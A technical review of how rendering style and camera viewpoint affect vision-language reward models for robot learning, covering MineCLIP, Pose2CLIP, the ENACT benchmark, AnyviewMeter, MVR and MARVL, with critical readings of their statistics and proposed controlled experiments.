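Where Minecraft training helped, CLIP learned both the game's drawing style and, from the narration, the meaning of players' terms. For example, a Nether portal is a gateway to another part of the game's world, and no photograph of a real one exists. A model that hadn't learned the term would fail in any rendering style. To separate the effects of style and vocabulary, researchers could make the game look more realistic with the texture packs and lighting add-ons players already use, then score the same moments with ordinary CLIP.

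A second test in the same paper measured how well each model recognises success. For four tasks, people picked out 100 successful and 100 failed attempts, and the models had to tell them apart. Ordinary CLIP got an F1 score of 98.4 (out of 100) for finding an ocean and 80.6 for digging a hole, but its scores of 48.7 for the portal and 54.1 for the carpet were below the 66.7 it would get by always answering "success". Both versions of MineCLIP scored above 97 on all four tasks.

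Fan and colleagues attribute the good results to texture, since oceans and holes in Minecraft look somewhat like real ones. If so, CLIP can work in a blocky world as long as the relevant part of it is recognisable. This is consistent with the cart-pole results, where CLIP worked well on a plain drawing of a stick on a box.

Recognising success was not enough to make a good reward. Ordinary CLIP could identify an ocean almost perfectly, but agents trained on its scores found one in only 9.9% of episodes. In the mountain car task with plain graphics, the score was also high at the flag but gave little guidance on the way there. A test of rendering style therefore has to cover intermediate states as well as the finished task.

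The same paper also compared the two models as image encoders for a policy. Agents that used MineCLIP's image encoder milked a cow in about 65% of episodes, both in familiar scenes and under new combinations of weather, lighting and terrain. Agents that used ordinary CLIP's encoder fell from 90% to 29%. The agents had learned by imitation, and the new terrain changed the task itself, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of lighting alone. The drop does show that a policy can perform worse when the scenery changes even if its reward is accurate, which is a reason to keep the policy's images fixed when testing the reward.

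### Human poses without the simulator's graphics

The humanoid offers better evidence because researchers can draw the same pose in two ways. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *GROVE*, as part of a method that avoids the simulator's graphics. They train simulated humanoids to follow instructions such as "conduct the orchestra", using a CLIP score and a reward that a language model writes as code.

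To get the CLIP score, they first drew a large collection of human poses in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with high-quality textures and realistic lighting. They drew each pose from five angles, from the front round to the back, ran the pictures through CLIP's image network, and averaged the five embeddings. Then they trained a small network, Pose2CLIP, to predict this average directly from the angles of the humanoid's joints. With $\theta$ for the joint angles and $v_1, \dots, v_5$ for the five views,

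$$\text{Pose2CLIP}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \text{CLIP}_I\big(\psi(\theta, v_k)\big).$$

During training, the program passes the joint angles to Pose2CLIP, which predicts a CLIP embedding. The reward is the cosine similarity between this prediction and the embedding of the instruction, as in the ordinary CLIP reward. CLIP therefore never scores the simulator's images, and the simulator doesn't need to render any.

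The training set has 1.7 million frames. Most come from recordings of human movement, but about 36,000 come from humanoids still in training, whose poses can be quite unlike a person's. On test poses, the predicted and actual embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.86.

#### The same poses in different graphics

Cui and colleagues measured how well several versions of the score agreed with people. They took a set of poses and a set of descriptions, and asked 25 people to rate how well each pose matched each description. Then they compared these ratings with the CLIP scores for the same pairs. For every description, they rescaled the values so that the worst pose got 0 and the best got 1. With $M$ for the table of scores and $H$ for the table of human ratings, the agreement is

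$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum (M-H)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum (M^2 + H^2)}},$$

which is 1 when the tables are identical.

| Version of the score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Simulator's pictures | 0.37 |
| Simulator's pictures with a red circle around the body | 0.38 |
| Simulator's pictures with a reworded description | 0.38 |
| Simulator's pictures with goal-baseline regularization | 0.36 |
| Blender pictures | 0.49 |
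| Pose2CLIP | 0.48 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that drawing style affects a CLIP reward. With the same poses and descriptions, and no policy training, better pictures raised the agreement from 0.37 to 0.49. Easier fixes, including goal-baseline regularization, had no comparable effect.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the agreement between unrelated scores depends on how the values are distributed. By this formula, it would be about 0.5 for two tables with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but close to 0 if people rated most pairs 0. We can therefore tell that the Blender pictures did better than the simulator's, but not how good either set is.

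The Blender figure also looks more like a person than the simulator's, which looks like a mannequin, so CLIP may have benefited from recognising a human body rather than from the lighting or textures. Testing a cartoon of a person would help separate these explanations.

#### Whether the policies improve

The same paper also compares humanoids trained with and without Pose2CLIP. Thirty people watched the results for five instructions and rated them from 0 to 10.

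| Reward | Task completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on the simulator's pictures | 6.11 | 5.94 |
| Pose2CLIP | 6.79 | 5.95 |
| CLIP on the simulator's pictures, plus written reward | 6.95 | 6.29 |
| Pose2CLIP, plus written reward | 7.92 | 6.79 |

Pose2CLIP raised the completion rating by 0.68 points on its own and by 0.97 alongside the written reward. The second comparison is more reliable, because the figures in the first row are identical to those Cui and colleagues report for AnySkill, an earlier system that may differ from theirs in other ways.

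Better graphics may not account for the whole gain. Pose2CLIP also learned from an average of five views, and averaging over views can help without any change in style, as it did for Cachet and colleagues. Training a second Pose2CLIP on the same five views in the simulator's own style would isolate the effect of the graphics. Training was also much faster with Pose2CLIP (7 minutes instead of 47 with the written reward) because it avoids rendering and processing images.

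Cui and colleagues also reran part of the original texture comparison, with a humanoid that had to bow. People rated the bow produced by Rocamonde and colleagues' method 1.66 out of 10 with the original textures and 3.48 with the improved ones. This supports the earlier finding that textures matter, on a new task and with outside raters, but the bow was still poor with the improved textures.

### Household scenes and newer models

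All of these experiments used CLIP or models derived from it. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested general-purpose VLMs in realistic simulated homes. The benchmark measures whether a model understands how a scene changes when a robot acts in it, and does not test rewards.

The pictures come from the robot's own camera during long household tasks. In the *forward* version of the test, the model gets the first picture, a list of actions in the right order and the later pictures in a random order, and has to sort the pictures. In the *inverse* version, the pictures are in order and the model has to sort the actions, such as the fridge opening or the robot picking up a knife with its right gripper. The main measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of individual steps that the model gets right.

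To test the effect of the images, Wang and colleagues used 300 questions, half of each kind, with sequences of 3, 6 or 9 steps. They changed one aspect of the images at a time and kept the questions and correct answers the same. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and InternVL3.5-241B, a large open-weight model. The results for GPT-5 mini are below.

| What changed | Standard | Variant | Change in pairwise accuracy |
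|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Ray tracing | Photo-like restyling, path tracing, or ray tracing with fewer lighting effects | Small, not significant ($p \geq 0.2$) |
| Field of view | Aperture 40 | Aperture 30 | Not significant ($p > 0.1$) |
| | | Aperture 60, aperture 80 or fisheye lens | Significantly worse ($p \leq 0.01$) |
| Camera height | 1.75 m | 2.25 m | Forward: −0.13, significant. Inverse: −0.06, not significant |
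| | | 1.5 m | Not significant |
| Robot's colour | Black and white | White, skin tone, or a random colour in each frame | Under 0.05, not significant ($p > 0.1$) |

Ray tracing and path tracing both simulate rays of light, but path tracing does so more faithfully. For the photo-like version, Wang and colleagues told an image generator to redraw each frame as a photograph and leave every object in place. InternVL3.5 showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy didn't change significantly with realism, and it fell by more than 0.05 in the camera settings that hurt GPT-5 mini, though fewer of those drops were statistically significant.

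#### How much the null result on realism rules out

The finding that realism made no difference is informative, but it covers a narrow range of rendering styles. The standard images come from a simulator designed to look photorealistic, and the least realistic version only switched off effects such as reflections and ambient light. The test included nothing like Minigrid, or even the plain MuJoCo humanoid. A model could be unaffected by reflections on a worktop and still fail to recognise a mountain drawn as a single curve.

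The test could also have missed a modest effect. Suppose the scores for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1. With 150 questions in each version, the difference between two averages then has a standard error of

$$0.35 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{150}} \approx 0.04,$$

and only changes of about 0.08 or more would count as significant. This fits the results for the high camera, where a drop of 0.13 was significant and one of 0.06 was not.

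Wang and colleagues could have estimated the difference more precisely from the same data. They used a test that treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both sets answer the same questions. Comparing the two answers to each question would remove the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. If the scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall from 0.04 to 0.018.

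They also tested InternVL3.5 on 960 questions about real videos from a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace. At six steps, its pairwise accuracy was 49% in the forward version and 58% in the inverse version, compared with 46% and 53% in the simulator. At nine steps, it was slightly lower than in the simulator on both versions, by no more than about three points. However, the scenes and tasks also differed, so easier real tasks could hide a loss from the change of style, and harder ones could hide a gain.

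#### Lens and camera height

The lens had a clearer effect than the graphics. Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs are biased towards pictures that resemble human vision, because most of their training images come from cameras with ordinary lenses held at about eye level.

Part of this may simply be due to lost detail. Every picture is 512 by 512 pixels, so when the lens takes in more of the room, each object covers fewer pixels and it is harder to see whether the gripper is touching the knife. A fisheye lens also bends straight edges, so the fisheye result may involve unfamiliar shapes as well as lost detail. Giving the model a larger picture, with as many pixels per object as before, would show how much of the loss is due to resolution.

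Changing the camera's height can hide the evidence needed to answer a question. Apart from a few special cases, such as slicing a pineapple, the questions only include changes that are visible in the before and after pictures, presumably as seen from the standard camera. Raising the camera by half a metre could hide something that was visible before, such as the inside of a low cupboard. Wang and colleagues lowered the camera by only 25 centimetres because relevant objects regularly disappeared from view when it was any lower. People answered the standard questions with a pairwise accuracy above 90% at every length. Having them answer the questions from the high camera too would show whether the evidence was still visible.

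#### From ordering pictures to giving rewards

A model that sorts pictures correctly doesn't necessarily give useful rewards. When sorting, it can compare the pictures with each other, but a reward model often has to score a single state. An ordering test would also miss a constant shift in the scores, which matters when training uses a success threshold. Conversely, a model may fail to put nine cooking steps in order and still tell whether a bowl is on a plate.

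The evidence on newer models is limited but fairly encouraging. Within the range of styles a modern household simulator can produce, rendering style has no detectable effect on how well two VLMs from 2025 understand a scene. Its effect on the rewards they give is an open question, as is the effect of much cruder graphics.

### Scoring the same state in two styles

By late 2026, researchers had all the techniques needed to measure how rendering style affects rewards, but they had used them for other purposes. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares the rewards for the same execution filmed by two cameras. Switching cameras changed the reward by 3.2% with the paper's own model, DiTaR, and by 18.5% with an older one, ReWiND. The same kind of comparison would work for rendering style, but this one varied the camera.

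*CriticHack* (2026) shows that one can also train policies while changing only the images that the reward model receives. The reward was Robometer's estimate of success in the last frame. In a stacking task, a control that only re-rendered the unchanged final state did not fix the reward, and three policies ended up stacking the wrong object in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts. When the program reset part of the state before rendering it, three other policies never stacked the wrong object. The reset changed the content of the image, so the result is not evidence about rendering style, but the same procedure would work for a second style.

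A controlled test of rendering style would start from a few hundred saved simulator states, including successes, failures and many states in between. Researchers would render each state in several styles, from flat colours to path tracing or a photorealistic reconstruction, keeping the camera and every object in the same place. People would check that each version still shows the evidence needed to judge the task. Otherwise, a flat rendering might omit the shadow under a cube, and an error caused by that missing evidence would be counted as the model misreading the image.

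The styles should also vary realism and recognisability separately, for example by including a clear cartoon of the scene. If the cartoon scores as well as the photorealistic version, clear shapes matter more in a simulator than compute-intensive lighting.

The reward model would then score every picture, and the analysis would compare each state's scores across styles. The average difference can't distinguish a constant shift from a change in the order of the states, so the analysis would also measure the share of state pairs whose order changes between styles. Scores along successful attempts would show whether the reward still guides the robot towards the goal in each style.

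The last step is to train policies on the rewards from each rendering style, with several training runs per style. All policies should receive the same input, preferably the exact positions of the objects. If policies then learn worse in one style, the difference must come from the reward rather than from what the policies observe.

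## The same scene from different cameras: AnyviewMeter and MVR

Researchers have measured reward errors on the same scene from different cameras, but not yet in different rendering styles. Tu and colleagues recorded the same simulated executions from 17 camera positions and measured how far a reward model's scores were from the true progress in each recording. They built AnyviewMeter by adapting Robometer (Liang et al., Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) to use camera geometry and several views at once. They have not trained a policy on AnyviewMeter's scores, but another project, MVR, has trained policies on scores from several viewpoints.

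### How Robometer scores a video

Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with about four billion parameters. The model processes text and images as *tokens*, small pieces that it represents as lists of numbers. Liang and colleagues insert a progress token after every frame. Attention layers let each token take in information only from earlier tokens, so the progress token after the fifth frame draws on the task sentence and the first five frames. A small network converts this token into ten probabilities, one for each tenth of the scale from 0 to 1. The score is the average of the midpoints of these tenths, weighted by their probabilities.

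In training, the model also compares pairs of videos and picks the one in which the task is done better. This lets it learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. On videos from new scenes, a version trained only on progress labels ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts with a Kendall's tau of 0.31. Adding pair comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

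Most of Robometer's training videos come from external cameras, and in some datasets Liang and colleagues selected the views. In one dataset, they left out the wrist camera because its narrow view often missed the object the robot was handling. In another, they kept one or two views per set-up that showed the whole scene and matched the instructions' use of "left" and "right". Selecting clear views makes sense for training, but it gives Robometer fewer examples of views that hide something.

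### One execution, seventeen cameras

Tu and colleagues used four tasks from the ManiSkill simulator: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking two cubes and inserting a peg sideways into a hole. Each task had 600 executions, of which 360 were successes, 120 were recoveries from a mistake and 120 were failures. They set aside 120 executions per task for testing and calculated true progress from the simulator's state. The failures apparently had no progress labels, so the errors below cover only successes and recoveries.

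The training cameras were within 90° of a reference direction, on either side. Sixteen of the 17 test cameras fell into four groups: those at familiar angles, those at the edge of the training range, those at far angles, and those with a narrower field of view. The edge and far cameras were between 1° and 61° outside the training range. The last camera stayed in one position and later served as a second view.

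The table shows the MAE from a single camera, first for the original Robometer and then after ordinary fine-tuning on the task's pictures.

| Task | Model | Familiar angles | Edge angles | Far angles | Narrower lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick cube | Original | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| Push cube | Original | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
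| | Fine-tuned | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| Stack cubes | Original | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.302 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
| Insert peg | Original | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.168 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.052 |

The original Robometer model had a high error from every group of cameras. If true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an MAE of 0.25. Robometer's MAE was about the same for pushing and higher for stacking. It was better at putting moments in order, with a Kendall's tau between 0.44 and 0.59, so its scores contained useful information even though their values were inaccurate. Tau also varied more with the camera than the MAE did. For pushing, it was 0.59 from the edge angles and 0.45 with the narrower lens.

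Fine-tuning reduced the error everywhere, but a viewpoint gap then appeared in two of the tasks. The error more than doubled from familiar to far angles for pushing and nearly doubled for inserting the peg, but it hardly changed for picking and stacking. Tu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the direction of movement may be the reason. Pushing a cube and inserting a peg are mostly horizontal movements, so the object crosses the picture when seen from some sides and moves straight towards or away from the camera when seen from others. A lifted cube moves up in the picture from every side.

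Similar errors across a row of the table do not make a model robust. For stacking, the fine-tuned model was off by about 0.14 from every group of cameras, so unfamiliar angles were not its main problem.

MAE also does not show the direction of the error, which can differ between models. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, zooming the camera lowered the reward from the older model VIPER across much of an episode and raised the reward from Diffusion Reward, another older model. ReWiND, a third, gave lower rewards after the zoom, but they still rose as the task advanced. A shift like ReWiND's harms training less, unless training uses a success threshold.

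### Averaging the scores of several cameras

The obvious way to use several cameras is to score each view separately and take the average. *RMTL* does this with six fixed cameras and trains a policy on the mean. The six scores for the same instant differ substantially. Their average is smoother over time than the score from any one camera, but it can still be wrong if several cameras miss the same thing.

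Tu and colleagues averaged the original Robometer's scores across cameras on 30 executions of the cube-picking task. The best camera's scores had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores lowered this to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501. If the worst camera's scores had been noise with the same spread as the best camera's, the correlation would have fallen only to about $0.788/\sqrt{2} = 0.56$. The worst camera's scores were therefore probably misleading, or varied more widely and dominated the average.

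For the peg task, giving more weight to cameras with a better view produced a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights. Averaging the original model's scores did help when Tu and colleagues paired each test camera with the fixed one, improving the order of moments in all four tasks.

Even with two good cameras, averaging their scores discards information that the views provide only together. Suppose a gripper has to be directly above a cube. The front camera shows whether it is lined up from left to right, and the side camera shows whether it is lined up from front to back. Each alignment holds half the time, independently of the other. The best score from one view alone is 0.5 when it shows the gripper lined up, because the other direction is unknown, and 0 when it shows the gripper out of line.

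| Gripper's position | Front score | Side score | Average | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lined up both ways | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lined up left to right only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lined up front to back only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Not lined up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that receives both pictures together can get every row right. The average still ranks the finished position first but gives it only half the correct score.

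The fine-tuned model shows a similar pattern. For picking up a cube from the far angles, averaging with the fixed camera raised tau from 0.801 to 0.831 but barely changed the MAE, which went from 0.099 to 0.101. If the errors of two equally good cameras were independent, averaging would have reduced the MAE by roughly 30%, so the model must have made much the same errors from both views. Averaging helped more when the far view was poor, lowering the MAE from 0.163 to 0.111 for pushing and from 0.112 to 0.076 for the peg.

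### Attaching a ray to each part of the picture

AnyviewMeter gives the model two things that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. One is information about where each camera is. A pixel shows whatever lies along a line running from the camera into the scene, and software can calculate this line if it knows the camera's lens and position. For the image point $(u,v)$, AnyviewMeter uses

$$\mathbf{c} = -R^{\top}\mathbf{t}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{R^{\top}K^{-1}[u,v,1]^{\top}}{\lVert R^{\top}K^{-1}[u,v,1]^{\top}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \mathbf{c}\times\mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = (\mathbf{d},\mathbf{m}).$$

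The matrix $K$ describes the lens, while $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ describe the camera's orientation and position. Together they determine the camera's centre $\mathbf{c}$ and the direction $\mathbf{d}$ in which the ray leaves it. Parallel rays can have the same direction, so the formula adds the moment $\mathbf{m}$ to distinguish them. For example, two cameras that point along the x-axis from heights of 1 and 2 metres both have $\mathbf{d} = (1,0,0)$, but their moments are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$. The six numbers in $\mathbf{r}$, called Plücker coordinates, identify the line.

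Each picture is 256 by 256 pixels, and the model divides it into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. A small network converts the ray through each patch's centre into a list of numbers, which AnyviewMeter adds to the patch's token. This addition is zero at the start of training, so the adapted model begins with Robometer's original behaviour and gradually learns how much to use the geometry.

The two-camera version also uses the rays in the attention layers, where they affect how strongly one patch draws on another. Two patches can't show the same point if their rays never meet. Even if the rays cross, the patches may show different points, because the crossing may be in empty space or behind an object that blocks one of the rays.

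Tu and colleagues tested the rays with a single camera on the cube-picking task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, rays lowered the MAE by 27% at familiar angles, 15% at the edge angles, 14% at the far angles and 21% with the narrower lens. Scores for the same moment also varied less between cameras, with a spread of 0.034 to 0.048 instead of 0.041 to 0.057.

So information about the geometry helps the model interpret a single picture, but it helped most at familiar angles. With rays, the error was about 0.078 at those angles and between 0.085 and 0.092 elsewhere. Cube picking also had almost no viewpoint gap without rays, so the same comparison for pushing, where the error had more than doubled at far angles, would be a better test of whether rays help with unfamiliar cameras.

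### Letting simultaneous views inform each other

The other addition concerns the order in which the model receives frames from two cameras, A and B. AnyviewMeter interleaves them in one sequence: A's first frame, B's first frame, A's second frame, B's second frame, and so on. Under Robometer's usual rule, tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so B's first frame can draw on A's first frame, but A's can't draw on B's, even though both show the same instant.

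*Synchronous block attention* changes this rule by letting all tokens from the same instant draw on each other, whichever camera they came from, and on everything earlier. They still can't draw on later instants. Tu and colleagues add one exception, a "self-readout mask" that stops a frame from drawing on its own progress token, which only summarises that frame again. The frame can still draw on the other camera's progress token, so the mask pushes the model towards combining the views. The final score comes from the last camera's progress token, which has access to both views, so scores don't need to be averaged across cameras.

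Adapting Robometer takes little compute. A full training run took about 3.6 hours on one graphics card. Most of Robometer's weights stay fixed, and the new attention rule adds no weights.

### What joint scoring gained in simulation

Across the four tasks and four groups of cameras, the joint model's MAE was 41 to 69% lower than the error from averaging the fine-tuned model's scores. These are the results for two of the groups:

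| Task | Averaged, familiar | Joint, familiar | Averaged, far | Joint, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick cube | 0.107 | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push cube | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert peg | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

This design makes part of the remaining error unavoidable. The highest possible score is 0.95, the midpoint of the top tenth, so a finished task always has an error of at least 0.05.

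The ordering of moments improved less than the MAE. For stacking at familiar angles, tau rose from 0.726 to 0.772, and for the peg only from 0.802 to 0.806. Pauses in the true progress limit how high tau can go, but the contrast suggests that much of the MAE gain comes from more accurate score levels. Accurate levels matter more for a success threshold than for a policy that only has to tell better states from worse ones.

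#### Attention or geometry

The name AnyviewMeter and the ray formula suggest that geometry explains the improvement, but the ablations indicate otherwise. For picking up a cube from far angles, the results were:

| Version | MAE |
|---|---|
| Two cameras, fine-tuned scores averaged | 0.1014 |
| Two cameras in one sequence, usual attention | 0.0494 |
| Two cameras in one sequence, block attention and self-readout mask | 0.0371 |
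| The same, with rays | 0.0335 |

Processing the pictures in one sequence accounts for about three-quarters of the total reduction. The new attention rule accounts for most of the rest, although that version also trained for twice as many steps. The rays account for about 5%. Tu and colleagues conclude that the attention configuration matters more than the rays when there are two cameras.

Even this small contribution from rays is uncertain. Adding them only to the picture tokens raised the MAE to 0.0403, while using them only in the attention layers lowered it to 0.0354. Results on the other tasks were also mixed. Under the usual attention rule, rays increased the error for pushing, and switching to block attention increased the error for stacking by about half until the team added the self-readout mask. Each version was trained only once, and the paper's confidence intervals account for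 the choice of test executions but not for variation between training runs. A difference of a few thousandths could easily disappear in a second run.

#### The help from the fixed camera

Every two-camera test paired the same fixed camera with a test camera that varied. The joint model's error for picking up a cube stayed between 0.033 and 0.037 whichever group the test camera came from. The model may have combined the views well, or it may have relied mainly on the fixed camera and ignored unfamiliar views.

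The averaged results allow a partial check. At any moment, the error of an average is at most the average of the two errors. The same holds for the MAE, so

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{fixed}} \ge 2\,\text{MAE}_{\text{averaged}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{other}} .$$

For picking up a cube at familiar angles, this gives $2 \times 0.1066 - 0.1071 = 0.106$, so the fine-tuned model's MAE from the fixed camera alone must have been at least 0.106. The same calculation gives at least 0.150 for stacking. The joint model reached 0.033 and 0.046, so the fixed camera's view was not easy for every model.

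A model trained only on the fixed camera might still do much better than the fine-tuned one, which had to handle many angles. Tu and colleagues report no such control. Testing the joint model with two unfamiliar cameras would also show how much it relies on the fixed view.

*Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) also feeds several camera streams into one network, because a robot's own arms can block its view of the work. The fused model clearly beat single-view models. This supports using more cameras, but it doesn't show whether processing the views together works better than averaging separate predictions from each.

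### The same test on a real arm

Tu and colleagues also filmed a real Franka arm with one fixed external camera and one wrist camera. The tasks were placing a cup on the plate of the same colour, picking up a cup and stacking cups. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Model | MAE | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Original Robometer, two cameras averaged | 0.160 | 0.680 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed camera | 0.104 | 0.849 |
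| Fine-tuned, wrist camera | 0.107 | 0.844 |
| Fine-tuned, two cameras averaged | 0.103 | 0.869 |
| AnyviewMeter, two cameras jointly | 0.081 | 0.892 |

The joint model reduced the error by about a fifth on each of the three tasks. The external and wrist cameras performed about equally well here, though other studies look more closely at when each one helps. As in the simulator, averaging improved the ordering of moments but hardly changed the MAE.

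The labels are weaker than in simulation because they simply rise with time, so a model could learn to predict them while ignoring the task. To prevent this, the team also trained and tested on videos that were reversed, frozen partway through or wound back a few frames before continuing. The models differed most clearly on the reversed videos, where tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 for the original model, 0.85 to 0.89 after fine-tuning and 0.90 to 0.93 for AnyviewMeter.

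A rewound success is still different from a real failure, in which a cup might slip or land on the wrong plate, and the recordings contained no real failures. Two of the tasks had only eight test demonstrations each. The real-robot tests also didn't include a joint version without rays, so their results can't separate the effect of attention from that of geometry. A harder test would use real executions in which the outcome is hidden from one camera but visible to another, as the survey by Liang and colleagues does.

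Using AnyviewMeter outside the laboratory also requires accurate camera positions, including the wrist camera's position at every frame. Tu and colleagues have not measured how small calibration errors affect it. A version with joint attention and no rays would avoid this requirement, and it was only slightly less accurate on the cube-picking task.

### MVR: training policies on several views

*MVR* (Multi-View Video Reward Shaping, ICLR 2026) addresses the step that AnyviewMeter leaves out. It trains simulated humanoids to walk, run, sit and balance, using a task reward from the simulator and extra guidance from video. It scores the videos with ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that compares a sentence with a short video instead of a single picture.

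MVR turns every ninth episode into a single video, filmed from a randomly chosen angle of 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° around the robot, so the number of videos doesn't grow with the number of viewpoints. ViCLIP scores each video against a sentence such as "a humanoid robot running".

#### A reward that no longer depends on the camera

The policy never receives ViCLIP's scores directly. MVR uses them to train a *state relevance function* $f(s)$, which takes the simulator's state, such as joint angles, and estimates how relevant that state is to the task. Suppose there are two videos, $\mathbf{o}_1$ and $\mathbf{o}_2$, with scores $F(l,\mathbf{o}_1)$ and $F(l,\mathbf{o}_2)$. MVR converts the difference into a probability that the first one is better, and does the same with the average relevance $\bar f$ of the states in each video:

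$$p_{\text{video}} = \sigma\big(F(l,\mathbf{o}_1) - F(l,\mathbf{o}_2)\big), \qquad p_{\text{state}} = \sigma\big(\bar f_1 - \bar f_2\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Training adjusts $f$ until the two probabilities agree as closely as possible across many pairs. The videos in a pair can come from different camera angles.

Once trained, $f$ gives a state the same value wherever the camera is, because it doesn't use an image. The training scores can still introduce a bias, for example if ViCLIP scores front views higher than back views. MVR chooses the camera direction at random, so this bias tends to average out. A second training objective makes the representations of states similar when their videos are similar according to ViCLIP, which helps when there are few videos from each direction.

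Random views also slightly penalize a fault that is visible from only one camera. If a bad posture lowers the score by 0.08 from one side and by nothing from the other three, the average penalty is 0.02, whereas a single camera on one of those three sides would give no penalty. The drawback is that $f$ needs the full state of the robot and nearby objects, which is available in a simulator but usually not in a physical set-up.

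#### Guidance that fades

Rewarding relevance directly would encourage the humanoid to hold whichever pose looks most like running. MVR instead compares each state with states $s'$ from a reference set, the ten sequences with the highest video scores so far:

$$r_{\text{guide}}(s) = \text{average over } s' \text{ of } \log \sigma\big(f(s) - f(s')\big), \qquad r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + w\, r_{\text{guide}}(s) .$$

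The weight $w$ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, whichever works best for the task. The comparison is meant to guide the policy strongly at first and then let the task reward take over.

Under *MVR*'s formula, the guidance has less influence as the policy's states come to resemble the reference set, but it doesn't quite vanish as the paper describes. Relevance lies between −1 and 1, so the guidance is about −2.13 when a state's relevance is as far below the reference's as possible, −0.69 when the two are equal and −0.13 when it is as far above as possible. A small increase in relevance raises the guidance by 0.88 times that amount at the low end, 0.5 times when the two are equal and 0.12 times at the high end. In successful episodes of a sitting task, the guidance in the last 100 steps fell to about 23% of its early value.

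The guidance is also always negative, which may explain why policies trained on it alone earned returns between 0.8 and 7.7 out of a possible 1,000. If an episode ends when the humanoid falls, as is common in such simulators, an always-negative reward favours falling at once. The video scores may therefore still have been useful despite the low returns. On 100 attempts at sitting, ViCLIP's raw score had a correlation of 0.91 with success.

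#### One view or four

With both rewards combined, *MVR* had the highest average return on five of nine humanoid tasks. To test the effect of viewpoint, the team also trained policies with videos from only one direction. The table compares these single views with random views on four tasks.

| Task | Worst single view | Average of the single views | Best single view | Random views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
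| Stand | 912 | 922 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 568 | 676 | 875 | 749 |
| Walk over slopes | 560 | 626 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 452 | 591 | 724 | 757 |

The paper reports that going from one view to four added 98, 96 and 98 points on the last three tasks, but those gains are relative to the 90° camera only. Random views scored 77 points higher than the best single view on the slopes and 33 higher for sitting, but 126 lower for running.

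Each figure averages three training runs, and many of the standard deviations exceed 100 points. The loss in running is actually the clearest of these three differences, because both versions gave fairly consistent results there. (One single-view result on the slopes has a standard deviation of exactly zero, which three separate runs could hardly produce.)

The best camera direction depended on the task. Running went best with the camera behind the robot. The other three tasks went best with it to one side, at 270°, though the choice hardly mattered for standing. Random views are a reasonable choice when the best camera is unknown, because they beat the average single view on three of the four tasks, never came last, and needed no extra rendering. Someone who can test all four cameras first may do better with one of them.

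*MVR* includes one task in which a humanoid walks through a forest of thin poles that often hide parts of its body. The return rose from 602 with the task reward alone to 956 with video guidance. This gain could come from the guidance itself rather than from its use of four views, because there was no single-view version for comparison. On a set of robot-arm tasks, adding a wrist camera changed the average success rate little, from 54% to 51%.

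#### Why joint use failed here

The team also tried giving ViCLIP all four videos at once. This required four times as much rendering and scoring, and did worse than random single views on all four tasks.

| Task | No video guidance | All four views at once | One random view at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 | 879 | 919 |
| Run | 648 | 673 | 749 |
| Walk over slopes | 515 | 596 | 735 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 512 | 511 | 757 |

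Several views in one input seem to help only if the model has learned how to use them. Joint processing was clearly better in AnyviewMeter, where Tu and colleagues trained their model to combine synchronised cameras. In MVR, ViCLIP's weights stayed fixed, and it received four videos joined together, an input quite unlike an ordinary video. *MVR* suggests that joining them disrupted the continuity of fast movements. This fits the results, since the joint version came closest to the random one for standing still.

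### MARVL: training CLIP to ignore the viewpoint

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead changed CLIP's image network. They rendered five robot-arm tasks from three viewpoints and plotted the embeddings. Pictures from the same camera clustered together, even when they showed different tasks. A reward based on such embeddings can change more when the camera moves than when the robot does something useful.

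To separate the two influences, the method uses two copies of CLIP's image network. One is meant to represent the scene, including the robot and the objects, and the other the viewpoint. A third network, the decoder, draws an image from both representations. During training, the first copy gets scene 1 from camera A, the second gets scene 2 from camera B, and the decoder must draw scene 1 as camera B would show it. It can succeed only if the first copy encodes the scene and the second encodes the viewpoint. Further training objectives make the scene representations of the same state from different cameras more similar and keep them aligned with the task sentences.

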